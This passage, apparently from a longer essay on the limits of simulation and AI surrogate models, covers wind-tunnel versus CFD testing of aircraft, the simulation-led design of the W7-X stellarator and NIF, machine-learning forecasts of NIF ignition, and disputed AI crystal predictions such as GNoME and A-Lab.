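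But the programmes differed in other ways. The 737-300 needed engines mounted close to the wing, and the wing of the later 737s was "highly constrained", in Tinoco's words, which may have left fewer options to test. Boeing's engineers had also learned from each earlier aircraft. The tunnels improved too, so designers could learn more about the real aircraft from each test. A small model in ordinary air has a much lower Reynolds number than a full-sized aircraft, and the flow around it can behave differently. The 777 was the first Boeing airliner whose developers used tests at high Reynolds numbers, up to 16 million. For the 787, Boeing put a half model in a European tunnel that can use pressurised nitrogen at temperatures down to about −158°C, which raises the Reynolds number by making the gas denser and less viscous.

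Ball still describes the 787's tunnel programme as extensive, and he maps nine sites in five countries where Boeing used tunnels for its airliners. Fighter development shows no reduction in tunnel testing. According to Raj, the F-22 took more than 40,000 hours of it. The F-35, designed about a decade later with better programs, had taken more than 48,000 hours since 2002, at 18 facilities. The comparison is imperfect because the F-35 comes in three versions, one of which can land vertically, but both aircraft must manoeuvre at steep angles, where the calculations are weakest.

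### Checking a calculation against a tunnel

Wind-tunnel measurements also have errors, because the tunnel walls and the support holding the model disturb the air, and engineers must correct for both. Flight tests use the actual aircraft at its actual Reynolds number, but nobody can measure the forces on it directly. Tinoco therefore treats neither as an absolute standard. Boeing used CFD to correct tunnel results by calculating how the flow would change between Reynolds numbers of 3 million and 40 million.

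A Boeing team spent nearly a year trying to make a program match a measured shock wave. The shock's position was so sensitive to the exact speed and angle that a close match was unlikely, and repeated tunnel tests did not settle where it was. In another case, the calculated lift matched the test but the pressures along the wing did not. Tinoco thinks the computer model probably had the wrong value for the wing's twist. The twist of a loaded wing is a measured input, and an error in it can look like a fault in the program.

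A fairer test came from the third Drag Prediction Workshop, a public comparison of CFD programs. Participants calculated how much the drag of a model airliner would change with the addition of a fairing, a smooth cover where the wing meets the body. Their answers varied widely, even though all the programs were considered validated. Tinoco removed the results that showed abnormal pressures because they predicted a large region of separated air at the joint, and the remaining answers agreed much better. He presented the filtered prediction in June 2006, and NASA's measurements of the model in October 2007 confirmed it. This is strong evidence that CFD can predict small changes in drag before a test, but an expert had to decide which calculations to trust. Tinoco defines "good enough" as "I know it when I see it", and adds that this takes seeing a great many comparisons.

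### Where simulation still fails

The calculations work best while air follows the surface of the wing. If a pilot raises the nose too far, the wing stalls: the air separates from its upper surface and forms large unsteady eddies, and the wing no longer produces enough lift. A wing's maximum lift before it stalls determines how slowly an aircraft can land, so designers need to know it accurately. But they have little reason to trust a turbulence model calibrated on attached or simple flows when it is applied to large separated eddies.

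Raj gives the example of a tailless combat drone. Researchers ran one program with several turbulence models and compared the results with a wind tunnel test. Above an angle of about 15 degrees, the models gave different values for lift, and none matched the measurement. The calculated tendency of the nose to pitch up or down disagreed at every angle. An engineer with no tunnel data would not have known which model to choose.

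A coarse grid can cause similar trouble. In an early simulation of the F-22, the calculated pressure fluctuations on the tail fins were far too small. A finer grid, which captured the slightly rounded front edge of each fin, gave results that agreed with the measurements. Raj says that the quality of such solutions is nearly impossible to judge without tunnel data, and that a normal design schedule leaves no time to search extensively for the best grid.

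NASA's CFD Vision 2030 study set out a plan for overcoming these limits, including methods that follow more of the eddies. Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), reports that programs from government, industry and software companies now give consistent values for maximum lift, and that several groups' results agreed closely once their grids were fine enough. Agreement between programs rules out many numerical errors, but programs that share the same physical assumption can all be wrong together. The comparisons also showed that a simulation must include the details of the tunnel itself. Another progress report in the magazine says that many of the plan's original milestones were behind schedule, with some of those for optimising a whole aircraft two years late.

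According to the announcement of a NASA workshop in May 2025, engineers still need methods that resolve the eddies to make accurate predictions near the edges of an aircraft's permitted speeds and angles. Aerospace America (2025) reports that the group promoting the plan made substantial progress on spacecraft that year. The group aims to run CFD directly inside flight simulations before the end of the decade, so that engineers no longer have to prepare most of the tables of aerodynamic forces that these simulations use.

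### What surrogate models could add

Designers need so many flow calculations that a fast surrogate is attractive. Suppose a team wants the forces on an aircraft at eight speeds, 20 angles of attack, five sideways angles and ten control-surface settings, a total of 8,000 cases. At four hours each, they would occupy one computer for more than three and a half years, or 100 computers for about two weeks. A surrogate that could learn from 500 of the cases and predict the rest would save about 94% of the computing. The next change to the wing might need only a few new simulations.

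Anandkumar, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, argues that AI will help science most by simulating physics well enough to reduce the number of experiments. She thinks an AI that only proposes ideas adds to the number waiting to be tested. She favours neural operators, networks that learn to turn one continuous field into another. For an aircraft, such a network might take the shape and the incoming wind and return the pressure everywhere on the surface.

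How much testing a surrogate model could save depends on its training data. A surrogate trained on RANS results would reproduce the errors of RANS near stall. Training on simulations that resolve the large eddies would avoid some of those errors, but each example takes far more computation. Wind tunnel data could also help, but collecting it requires building and testing physical models.

A network trained on ordinary airliners may interpolate well between two similar wings but fail on an unfamiliar shape, such as an aircraft whose wing and body form a single surface. Checking promising designs in the slower, full simulator, as Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues did for detectors, should also work for a wing in cruise, where that simulator is reliable. Near stall, the simulator itself may be wrong, so the designer still needs wind tunnel tests.

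### What regulators accept

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker must show regulators that it meets safety rules. "Certification by analysis" means replacing some of the physical tests with calculations. Ball asked in 2008 when certification by simulation would arrive. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues (2025), from Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the German Aerospace Center, write in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* that certification still rests fundamentally on physical testing.

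Regulators accept CFD as evidence when a company adds a radome, the smooth cover over an antenna on top of an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, let companies use it to show that an aircraft already found free of excessive vibration will remain so with the new radome. Companies have used analysis to certify large antennas since the early 2000s, including on the Airbus A330-200 and Boeing 737-8. In these cases the calculation covers only a small change to an aircraft that has already passed its flight tests, which a new aircraft has not done.

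Before calculation can be used more widely, a company must show how wrong its results might be in untested conditions. Bekemeyer and colleagues have set a trial problem in which teams calculate the loads on a radome about three metres long, at up to 96% of the speed of sound, and state their confidence in the answer. The organisers list 21 sources of uncertainty, including the turbulence model, differences between the drawing and the finished part, and the error of any surrogate. Teams are due to present results in January 2027. The organisers do not say how much confidence a regulator should require, because the industry and the authorities have yet to agree on it. They also say it is unclear how far test data from one aircraft can support calculations for the next. This uncertainty would matter most for a radically new design, because there is the least test data from similar aircraft.

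Analysis has been proposed for more uses than it has been accepted for. A recommended practice from AIAA (2021) covers performance, handling, steady loads and the interaction between air forces and a flexible structure. JAXA's *Research and Development on Aircraft Certification DX(Flyability)* (2025), a project report from the Japanese space agency, describes plans to calculate an aircraft's balance and stability and compare the results with flight-test data, which the agency needs to show that it can reduce flight testing.

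Pilots still measure a new airliner's stall speeds and its take-off and landing performance, and check how it handles, including with an engine shut down. They also fly it faster than its normal maximum speed to check for flutter, a vibration that can grow until it breaks the structure. The Boeing 787 first flew in December 2009 and received its US certificate about 20 months later. In between, Boeing suspended test flights for about six weeks after an onboard electrical fire, a fault that airflow calculations could not have revealed.

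## Two fusion machines designed by simulation

Physicists designed two fusion experiments, Wendelstein 7-X (W7-X) in Germany and the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, largely by simulation, using known physical laws. W7-X reduced the heat loss its designers had targeted. NIF missed its goal by a wide margin in its first campaign, which ended in 2012, and reached it ten years later.

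Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Its reaction rate falls quickly below about 120 million kelvin. At that temperature, the fuel is a plasma, a gas of electrons and bare nuclei. To release more energy than it takes in, a plasma must be hot, dense and slow to lose its heat. W7-X uses magnets to hold a thin plasma for seconds or minutes. NIF uses lasers to squeeze a speck of fuel to very high density for less than a billionth of a second.

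### How a stellarator loses heat

Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a ring-shaped field can keep a plasma away from the walls. The lines also have to twist as they go around the ring, or the particles would drift out. The leading type of machine, the tokamak, produces part of this twist by driving a current through the plasma. A stellarator, such as W7-X, produces all of it with coils outside the plasma, which makes it easier to run continuously.

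The drawback is that the twisted coils leave ripples in the strength of the field. Beidler, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration of reduced neoclassical energy transport in Wendelstein 7-X*, explain that these ripples trap some particles, which bounce back and forth over a short distance and can drift out of the plasma unless a collision frees them first. Collisions become rarer as the plasma heats up, so the loss grows steeply:

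Q ∝ ε^(3/2) · T^(9/2) / (R · B²)

Here Q is the energy that escapes per second, ε is a measure of the ripple, T is the temperature, R is the radius of the ring and B is the average strength of the field. Doubling the temperature multiplies the loss by about 23. The corresponding loss in a tokamak grows only with the square root of the temperature, so doubling it multiplies the loss by 1.4. Physicists call this kind of loss "neoclassical". It comes from the orbits and collisions of individual particles. Turbulence adds a separate loss.

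A larger ring or stronger magnets would reduce the neoclassical loss in a stellarator but would cost much more. The designers of W7-X therefore used computers to find a field with very little effective ripple. They wanted a ripple of a few per cent at most, low enough for a future reactor with 1,500 cubic metres of plasma. Seen from above, their machine is nearly a pentagon. The field is strongest at the corners, where it curves most sharply, and most of the trapped particles sit in other regions, where they drift slowly.

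W7-X holds about 30 cubic metres of plasma in a ring with a radius of 5.5 metres. *A Wendelstein-7X Profile Database for Informed Transport Studies* (2025) describes it as the first device optimised to reduce neoclassical loss. Its design was published in 1990, according to the references in *Benign saturation of ideal ballooning instability in a high-performance stellarator* (2024), and the machine began operating in 2015.

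### How the team confirmed the reduction

In most W7-X plasmas, turbulence carries away so much heat that the neoclassical loss hardly matters, so it is hard to check whether the optimisation worked. Beidler and colleagues therefore chose a plasma with unusually little turbulence, from 18 September 2018. The operators had fired 28 pellets of frozen hydrogen into it at 30 a second, which raised its density and temporarily helped it hold heat. With only 4.5 megawatts of heating, its centre reached more than 2.5 kiloelectronvolts, or about 29 million kelvin.

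The team then asked whether a stellarator with more ripple could have produced the same plasma. They used the measured temperatures and densities to calculate the neoclassical loss in several magnetic fields. Two were from the Large Helical Device, a Japanese stellarator of nearly the same volume, with size and field strength adjusted for a fair comparison. In both, the calculated loss exceeded the heating power in part of the plasma, which is impossible in a steady state. W7-X can also run with a different balance of coil currents that gives 2.5 to 3.5 times as much ripple. With that setting, the electrons would have lost five times as much heat, and the total loss would have come close to the heating power.

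This evidence is strong, but it is indirect because it depends on the calculated losses being right. Several groups had checked their programs against one another, and Beidler and colleagues know of no published experiment in which a stellarator lost less heat than neoclassical theory allows. Changing the assumed temperatures by about 10% did not alter the conclusion. The team also measured the electric field inside the plasma, which helps hold the nuclei in, and the measurements agreed with the theory.

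### The loss that nobody had optimised

Besides low ripple, the designers' goals included a stable plasma and good confinement of fast particles. Beidler and colleagues do not list reducing turbulence as a goal. Simulating turbulence in such a complicated field would have been far beyond the computers of the 1980s, much as resolving every eddy around a wing is beyond today's.

Turbulence now usually limits W7-X's performance. Stellarators generally hold heat about as well as tokamaks of the same volume, so removing most of the neoclassical loss has not yet given W7-X a large overall advantage. The pellets seem to help because they make the density fall steeply from the centre to the edge. In the 2018 experiment the best conditions lasted about 230 milliseconds, whereas the designers planned for 30 minutes of continuous heating. Beidler and colleagues expected that longer runs would probably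 need a new, continuous pellet injector.

The 2018 plasma was also far from the conditions a reactor needs. Its "triple product", which is its density times its temperature times how long it holds its heat, reached about 5.3 × 10¹⁹ keV·s/m³. That was a record for stellarators, but net energy requires roughly 3 × 10²¹.

Designers can now include turbulence in their calculations. *Reduced turbulent transport in the quasi-isodynamic stellarator configuration CIEMAT-QI4* (2024) reports lower turbulent losses in a newer field shape. That shape is so far only a design, so confirming the lower losses in a real plasma would require building another machine.

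### Squeezing fuel with lasers

NIF belongs to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL). Its 192 laser beams enter a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser and heat the inner walls, which give off X-rays. A capsule about two millimetres across sits in the middle, with a layer of frozen deuterium and tritium inside a solid shell. The X-rays burn off the outside of the shell, and the escaping material pushes the rest inwards, as exhaust pushes a rocket. According to Kritcher, who led the design of the successful shot, the capsule shrinks to about 1/25 of its original radius. That reduces its volume more than 15,000-fold.

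The centre then becomes hot enough for fusion, which produces fast helium nuclei. If the nuclei heat the surrounding fuel faster than it cools, the reaction spreads. NIF's physicists define ignition as releasing more fusion energy than the lasers delivered.

Physicists knew the laws that govern the implosion but lacked important inputs. *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* acknowledges that they did not fully understand ignition or know every relevant material property when they set the specifications. The campaign's goal was to demonstrate ignition, if possible, by the end of September 2012. Installing and testing equipment took about half of its three years. By the end, the team had fired nearly three dozen shots with frozen fuel, according to *Modeling Ignition Experiments and the Role of Mix*, and none had ignited.

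*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) reports that the best simulation programs had predicted that the designs would ignite, or at least heat themselves substantially. Crandall found no systematic fault with the laser or its operation. The compressed fuel had reached 85% of the required areal density (density multiplied by thickness), but only a third to a half of the required pressure. NIF's score for progress towards ignition, which equals 1 at a yield of one megajoule, was 0.1. The reviewers were mainly concerned that the programs were too inaccurate to help much in choosing the next experiment.

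### Where the missing energy went

A shot from March 2012 produced 4.2 × 10¹⁴ neutrons, equivalent to about 1.2 kilojoules of fusion energy. Clark and colleagues later analyzed this shot by adding known imperfections to the simulation and recording how much each one reduced the yield. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces their analysis.

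| Simulation or measurement | Neutrons | Reduction from the perfect case |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly symmetrical implosion | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | about 8-fold |
| Membrane holding the capsule only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 15-fold |
| All imperfections, two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 30-fold |
| All imperfections, three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 55-fold |
| Measured yield | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 80-fold |

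The largest single cause was the "tent", a very thin membrane that holds the capsule in place. It leaves a small dent in the imploding shell, which grows until cold fuel breaks into the hot centre. The capsule's surface roughness alone reduced the simulated yield fivefold.

Crandall describes another limit, which reviewers called a "mix cliff". The yield dropped sharply when more than about 300 nanograms of shell material had mixed into the fuel. This happened at implosion speeds above 300 kilometres per second, but the design called for 370. At 300 kilometres per second, each gram of the shell carries about a third less kinetic energy than at 370.

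The X-rays were also hard to predict. To match the capsule's measured motion, modellers had to correct the X-ray drive by up to 60%, and the correction changed during the shot. A better equation of state for the shell (its pressure at each density and temperature) reduced the correction to about 20%. Rosen (2014) adds that instabilities between the laser light and the plasma in the gas-filled cylinder weakened the drive and made it harder to implode the capsule symmetrically.

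A better designer might have foreseen some of these problems in 2009, since the membrane and the rough surfaces could be simulated and no new law was needed to explain their effects. But the simulations that came closest to the measured results relied on what researchers had learned from the shots. Osolin (2015), in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, says that these simulations included effects identified since the campaign. An earlier model, described in *A High-Resolution Integrated Model of the National Ignition Campaign Cryogenic Layered Experiments*, matched the measured shock speeds only after researchers changed the laser power in the simulation. An AI that had more computing power and searched more thoroughly might have found the membrane problem sooner, but it would still have needed measurements of how much X-ray energy reached the capsule.

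W7-X also had an easier task than NIF. Its designers set out to reduce one kind of loss, which depends on how particles move through a field that the coils largely determine. If they had promised a specific total heat loss, turbulence could have made them miss that target too. At NIF, a good result required every stage of the implosion to work. Kritcher puts the boost from self-heating at 15 to 30 times at the point where the burn begins to spread, so an implosion that falls just short yields far less.

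### Ten years of shots

Some of Crandall's reviewers expected ignition within a few years. It took ten years, partly because LLNL could fire only about ten full-scale deuterium-tritium shots a year.

The researchers first changed the timing of the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable, and in 2013 they saw clear self-heating. Edwards (2014) noted that these gentler implosions matched the simulations better, but that ignition would require stronger compression. The team later replaced the plastic shells with diamond, put less gas in the cylinder and shortened the laser pulse. Larger capsules made better use of the X-rays, and in late 2020 the fuel supplied most of its own heating.

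In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules, about 70% of the laser energy. Repeat shots released less, because small differences between capsules and laser pulses had a very large effect. The team then raised the laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 megajoules and thickened the capsule. On 5 December 2022 a NIF shot released 3.15 megajoules, about 1.5 times the laser energy. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used.

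The simulations were still inaccurate after this success. *Modeling Lessons from the Build-A-Hohlraum Campaign*, a conference abstract from 2024, reports that they routinely predict the peak of neutron production about 400 trillionths of a second too early and get the capsule's shape wrong. To match the measurements, modellers remove about 20% of the laser energy from the simulations, and they do not expect this correction to hold at other scales.

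### The forecast before the successful shot

A few days before the December shot, an LLNL team led by Brian Spears told the laboratory's leaders that it had about a 50% chance of ignition. FedScoop reports that machine learning supplied only the forecast, while the design came from traditional methods. Kruse, Kur and colleagues, in *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, and Kustowski and colleagues describe the procedure:

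1. The team ran about 30,000 two-dimensional simulations of the August 2021 design. They varied eight inputs, such as the symmetry of the X-rays and the amount of shell material in the fuel, and trained a surrogate model on the results.
2. They worked backwards from the measurements of the August 2021 shot and its repeats to find which inputs could have produced each result. This took about a million evaluations, too many for the full simulation.
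3. They combined the answers into a statistical description of what tends to go wrong at NIF and which faults tend to occur together.
4. They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adapted the surrogate to them, and fed the same pattern of faults through it, with small changes for the new design. The probability of ignition was the share of predicted yields that exceeded the laser energy.

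LLNL gives the probability as 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the August 2021 design. In slides from November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues give 48% and 7% for the two designs. Spears and colleagues give 74% in their paper on the method, published in *Science* in August 2025. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that later changes to the model's physics raised its figure from 50 to 70%, so the leaders did not see the 74% figure before the shot.

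A single success is weak evidence that a 50% forecast was well judged. It favours the model by five to one over a sceptic who gave a 10% chance, but not at all over someone who simply guessed 50%. The yield forecast is more informative. The team had predicted two to three times the 2021 record, and the result was 2.3 times. Team member Kelli Humbird said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots with the new design agreed with the predictions. That is better evidence, though it is the team's own assessment and the shots used a design close to the one it had already modelled.

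### How much the forecast owed to earlier shots

The team needed data from earlier shots to calculate this probability, because the simulations predict the yield from a given set of faults but not which faults to expect. In an article from LLNL (2024), Spears calls a surrogate trained only on simulations "not good enough" because it inherits the simulation program's errors. His group therefore retrains part of such models on experimental data. Humbird, Peterson and colleagues combined simulations with experimental data in *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021), before the record shot of August 2021.

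The shot data alone would not have been enough either. None of the earlier shots had ignited, and the repeats used the old capsule and less laser energy. Kustowski and colleagues point out that a simple curve fitted to past yields does not transfer to a new design. The simulations gave the reason to expect that a thicker capsule would tolerate more faults.

A forecast made without the repeat shots would show how much accuracy they added. They probably added a lot, because they also corrected for some of the simulation's own errors. The team works backwards from a measurement to find inputs that make the simulation match it, and those inputs can include values that compensate for missing physics. This works well for a design similar to the old one, but the errors might change for a very different design. Chemists saw a similar change when they fitted a reaction barrier to measured rates and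 found that the best-fitting value varied with temperature.

### Stellarators designed with AI

Recent work on stellarators uses AI mainly to speed up the search for a good magnetic field. *ConStellaration* (2025) provides about 158,000 computed plasma shapes from roughly the same family of fields as W7-X, and standard design problems for comparing search methods. It also describes a trained model that proposes workable shapes without running the slow physics simulation each time.

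*Diffusion for Fusion* (2025) treats the task as inverse design and trains a generative model on existing shapes to generate new ones. The model produced stellarators with characteristics absent from its training data.

An October 2026 dataset covers a calculation that takes more computing time. A reactor must hold the fast helium nuclei from fusion long enough for them to heat the plasma, so designers simulate the paths of many particles through a design's magnetic field. *Generative modeling for fusion* (2026) explains that this takes too long during the search, so designers almost always leave it until afterwards as a check. The dataset contains such simulations for 180,000 plasmas. A surrogate trained on it could let a search program reject leaky fields much earlier and predict where escaping particles would heat the wall.

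All three projects produce designs on paper, whereas W7-X is a built machine designed with an older kind of computer search. *ConStellaration* covers only the outer shape of the plasma and notes that a complete design also needs coils and many other systems. Designers would also have to check separately for turbulence, the loss that limits W7-X, because calculating particle paths in a fixed field does not simulate it.

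A faster design search would have shortened only part of the 25 years between the published design of W7-X and its first operation, because those years included much more than calculation. One of the *ConStellaration* problems is to design a stellarator that is simple to build. A good solution could save more time than a faster search would, if engineers can make coils to match.

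## New crystals and superconductors predicted from quantum mechanics

The designers of W7-X and NIF worked mostly with existing materials, but many materials scientists want substances that nobody has made. Quantum mechanics determines in principle which crystals can exist, and computer programs have used it to propose hundreds of thousands of new ones. Laboratories have tried to make only a tiny share of these, and many attempts produced a known material or a mixture. Prediction has been much more successful for one group of superconductors, though they superconduct only under enormous pressure.

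### How a calculation judges stability

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in every direction. To judge whether a new crystal could be stable, a program calculates its energy per atom with DFT. It then finds the combination of other materials that has the same elements in the same proportions and the lowest energy per atom. If that combination has less energy per atom than the new crystal, the crystal can release energy by breaking down into those materials.

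Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −500 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom relative to the pure elements. The four atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of −250 meV per atom. If DFT gives −270 meV per atom for A₃B, the compound is stable by 20 meV per atom. If DFT gives −240 meV, A₃B is 10 meV per atom too high and should tend to break up into AB and A. On a graph of energy against composition, the lines joining the stable materials form the "convex hull", and researchers describe a candidate by how far above or below the hull it lies.

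Margins of this size are small compared with the errors of DFT. For molecules, most functionals miss chemical accuracy, which is 1 kcal/mol, or 43 meV per molecule. Only part of the error cancels between similar crystals. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up 31 proposed compounds in more than one public database. For 14 of them, one database put the compound below the hull of its competitors and another put it above.

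The hull also includes only materials that somebody has already calculated, so a missing competitor makes a candidate look more stable than it is. The hull describes crystals at absolute zero, and a crystal above it may still last indefinitely. Diamond, for example, has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange into graphite.

### GNoME's 380,000 crystals

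GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a surrogate model for the energies of crystals. Its first version was trained on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database, according to *EmpireDB* (2024). The system generated candidates by altering known crystal structures and by trying random arrangements of atoms for given chemical formulas. DFT calculations then checked the promising candidates, and the results were added to the training data.

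*Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) reports a total of about 2.2 million new structures that were stable relative to previously known materials. About 380,000 of these were highly stable, meaning they remained stable when the new structures were also compared with each other.

DeepMind said that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable structures. This is good evidence that GNoME can find real crystals, because the model was not trained on those results. But they make up only 0.2% of the list, and chemists tend to choose the compounds that are easiest to make, so they provide little evidence of how many of the others could exist.

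Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the list and found little evidence of candidates that were novel, credible and useful at once, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). These aims can conflict, since a small change to a known crystal is easy to believe but not very new. The stability calculation also does not show whether a crystal has useful properties, such as conducting electricity, storing lithium or resisting heat. Each of those needs further calculations or measurements.

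### A-Lab's 17 days

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make some of the predicted compounds. Its targets came from the Materials Project, and the team checked them against a DeepMind database. For each target, a machine-learning model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes by analogy with similar materials, and a second model set the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by the angles at which their layers of atoms reflect X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program proposed different starting powders.

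Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Chemistry World reports that the lab ran 21 experiments a day. About three months later, in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They judged that about two thirds were probably known compounds in which some of the atoms are disordered, and that other chemists had already reported most of the rest.

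The A-Lab team replied in an *Author Correction*, which *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* dates to 2026. Szymanski and colleagues write that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36, while four remained inconclusive. They also removed the word "novel" from the paper's title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

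The corrected count of 36 out of 57 shows that robots can make compounds for which their software had no recipe. This is useful progress in automation, but it is not evidence for the more exciting claim made in 2023, that the predictions led to new materials.

### Atoms that share a position

Much of the dispute comes from a simplification in the databases. A DFT calculation assigns a specific element to each position in the repeating unit, but in many real crystals, two elements share a set of positions at random. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that about half of the entries in the main database of measured inorganic crystals have some of this disorder.

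Heat favours disorder. At temperature T, a crystal tends towards the arrangement with the lowest free energy:

G = E − T·S

Here E is the energy and S the entropy, which grows with the number of ways to arrange the atoms. If two elements share a set of positions equally, the entropy is k·ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000°C this lowers the free energy by 76 meV per shared position, or 38 meV per atom if half of the atoms sit on such positions. An ordered crystal is stable at this temperature only if its energy is lower than that of its disordered version by more than this amount. The advantage of disorder shrinks as the crystal cools, but by then the atoms barely move, so the disorder can remain.

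Szymanski and colleagues counted partly disordered products as successes because standard calculations cannot represent a position that is half one element and half another. Leeman and colleagues consider the disordered compound a different material. Leeman's standard is safer for a designer, since properties calculated for the ordered crystal may not hold for the disordered one.

The same problem affected MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft that proposes crystals with properties the user asks for. As a demonstration, the team asked for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals (GPa). MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and the sample the team made measured 169 GPa, which was roughly right. According to *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025), the sample was a disordered version of the predicted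 crystal. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971.

Diffraction cannot always show whether a crystal is ordered. Iron and cobalt differ by only one electron, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. For two aluminium compounds containing both metals, Di Gianluca and colleagues calculate that the extra peaks from an ordered arrangement would be at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest peak. Their measurements fitted the ordered and disordered models equally well.

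### A test of 34 predictions

Di Gianluca and colleagues chose 34 three-element compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, then heated some samples for a week at 1,000°C. Only six samples contained a structure that at least one database had predicted to be stable. Two more had the predicted composition but a different ordered structure. Ten formed a disordered structure related to the predicted one, and 11 separated into a mixture of other materials. The remaining five gave a different solid solution or a pattern that the team could not interpret.

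The team had tried to exclude known compounds, but three of the eight successes were already in the literature. One of those three was in the database of measured crystals, but the Materials Project still labelled it "theoretical". By the strictest count, three of the 34 predictions produced new materials: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si.

Other groups have had very different success rates, as Di Gianluca and colleagues describe.

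| Test | Attempted | Counted as made | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier's group | 16 | 15 | Predicted ordered structure, new composition |
| Narayan's group | 15 | 0 | Sulfides and selenides |
| Prein's group | 16 | 7 | Six of the seven already reported |
| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36 | New to the software; partial disorder allowed |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | Two in a different ordered structure; three already reported |

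Gautier's group did best with a much narrower search, limited to one family of compounds, with 18 outer electrons per formula unit, for which chemists have good intuition. For every combination of elements, it calculated the energies of the known competitors and likely unknown ones. Its six purest products were stable by at least 130 meV per atom, about five times the typical margin of the eight successes in the newer test. An AI that proposed fewer candidates and checked each one more thoroughly might therefore save more laboratory time than one that produced another million candidates.

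Filters that need little computing may help too. Di Gianluca and colleagues used one machine-learning model to estimate the risk of disorder from the chemical formula, and another to check whether small vibrations would make the structure collapse. Of the 34 compounds, 11 had a low risk of disorder, passed the vibration check and lay below the hull in one large database. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the researchers worked out these criteria from the same 34 results, so the filter has not yet been tested fairly. A few of the compounds that failed to form by arc melting might also form by a gentler method.

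### Finding a recipe

Even when a compound is correctly predicted to be stable, researchers still have to find a way to make it. Only 30% of the 353 recipes A-Lab tried produced their target. Starting powders usually react in stages, and an early stage can produce an intermediate so stable that little energy remains to drive the last step. A-Lab's first recipes for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, produced two such intermediates, which left only 8 meV per atom for the final reaction. Its planning program found a route through a different intermediate, which left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

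Of the 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. The team later made two of these by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to a higher temperature. For one target, an ingredient evaporated, and another target turned into a glass. Three failures probably came from errors in the calculations. In one case, DFT had put a competing oxide, LaMnO₃, 120 meV per atom above the hull, although chemists make it routinely. Theory had not predicted that the last target would be stable.

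The laws that govern these reactions are known, but computers cannot simulate a reaction in full. A cubic grain of powder one micrometre wide holds about 10¹¹ atoms. To follow their vibrations, a simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating four hours in the furnace would take about 10¹⁹ steps. So chemists rely on past recipes and trial and error. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, told Popular Science in *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* that two weeks of trying is sometimes enough, "and sometimes six months in the lab and you're nowhere".

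Researchers at A-Lab are trying to collect the missing data. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a new furnace that will track each synthesis as it happens. The researchers now mostly know only what went into the furnace and what came out.

### Superconductors that theory found first

In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the atoms cause electrons to pair up, and the pairs move without resistance. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained this in 1957. Neil Ashcroft later suggested looking at compounds rich in hydrogen, because hydrogen is the lightest atom and vibrates fastest. Theorists can estimate the critical temperature, below which the resistance disappears, with a formula developed by William McMillan and refined by Philip Allen and Robert Dynes:

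Tc = (ω/1.2) · exp[ −1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ)) ]

Here ω is an average vibration frequency, expressed as a temperature, λ is the strength of the link between electrons and vibrations, and μ represents the repulsion between electrons. Theorists can calculate ω and λ with DFT. They usually take μ from a customary range of 0.10 to 0.13, which earlier work on superconductors supports.

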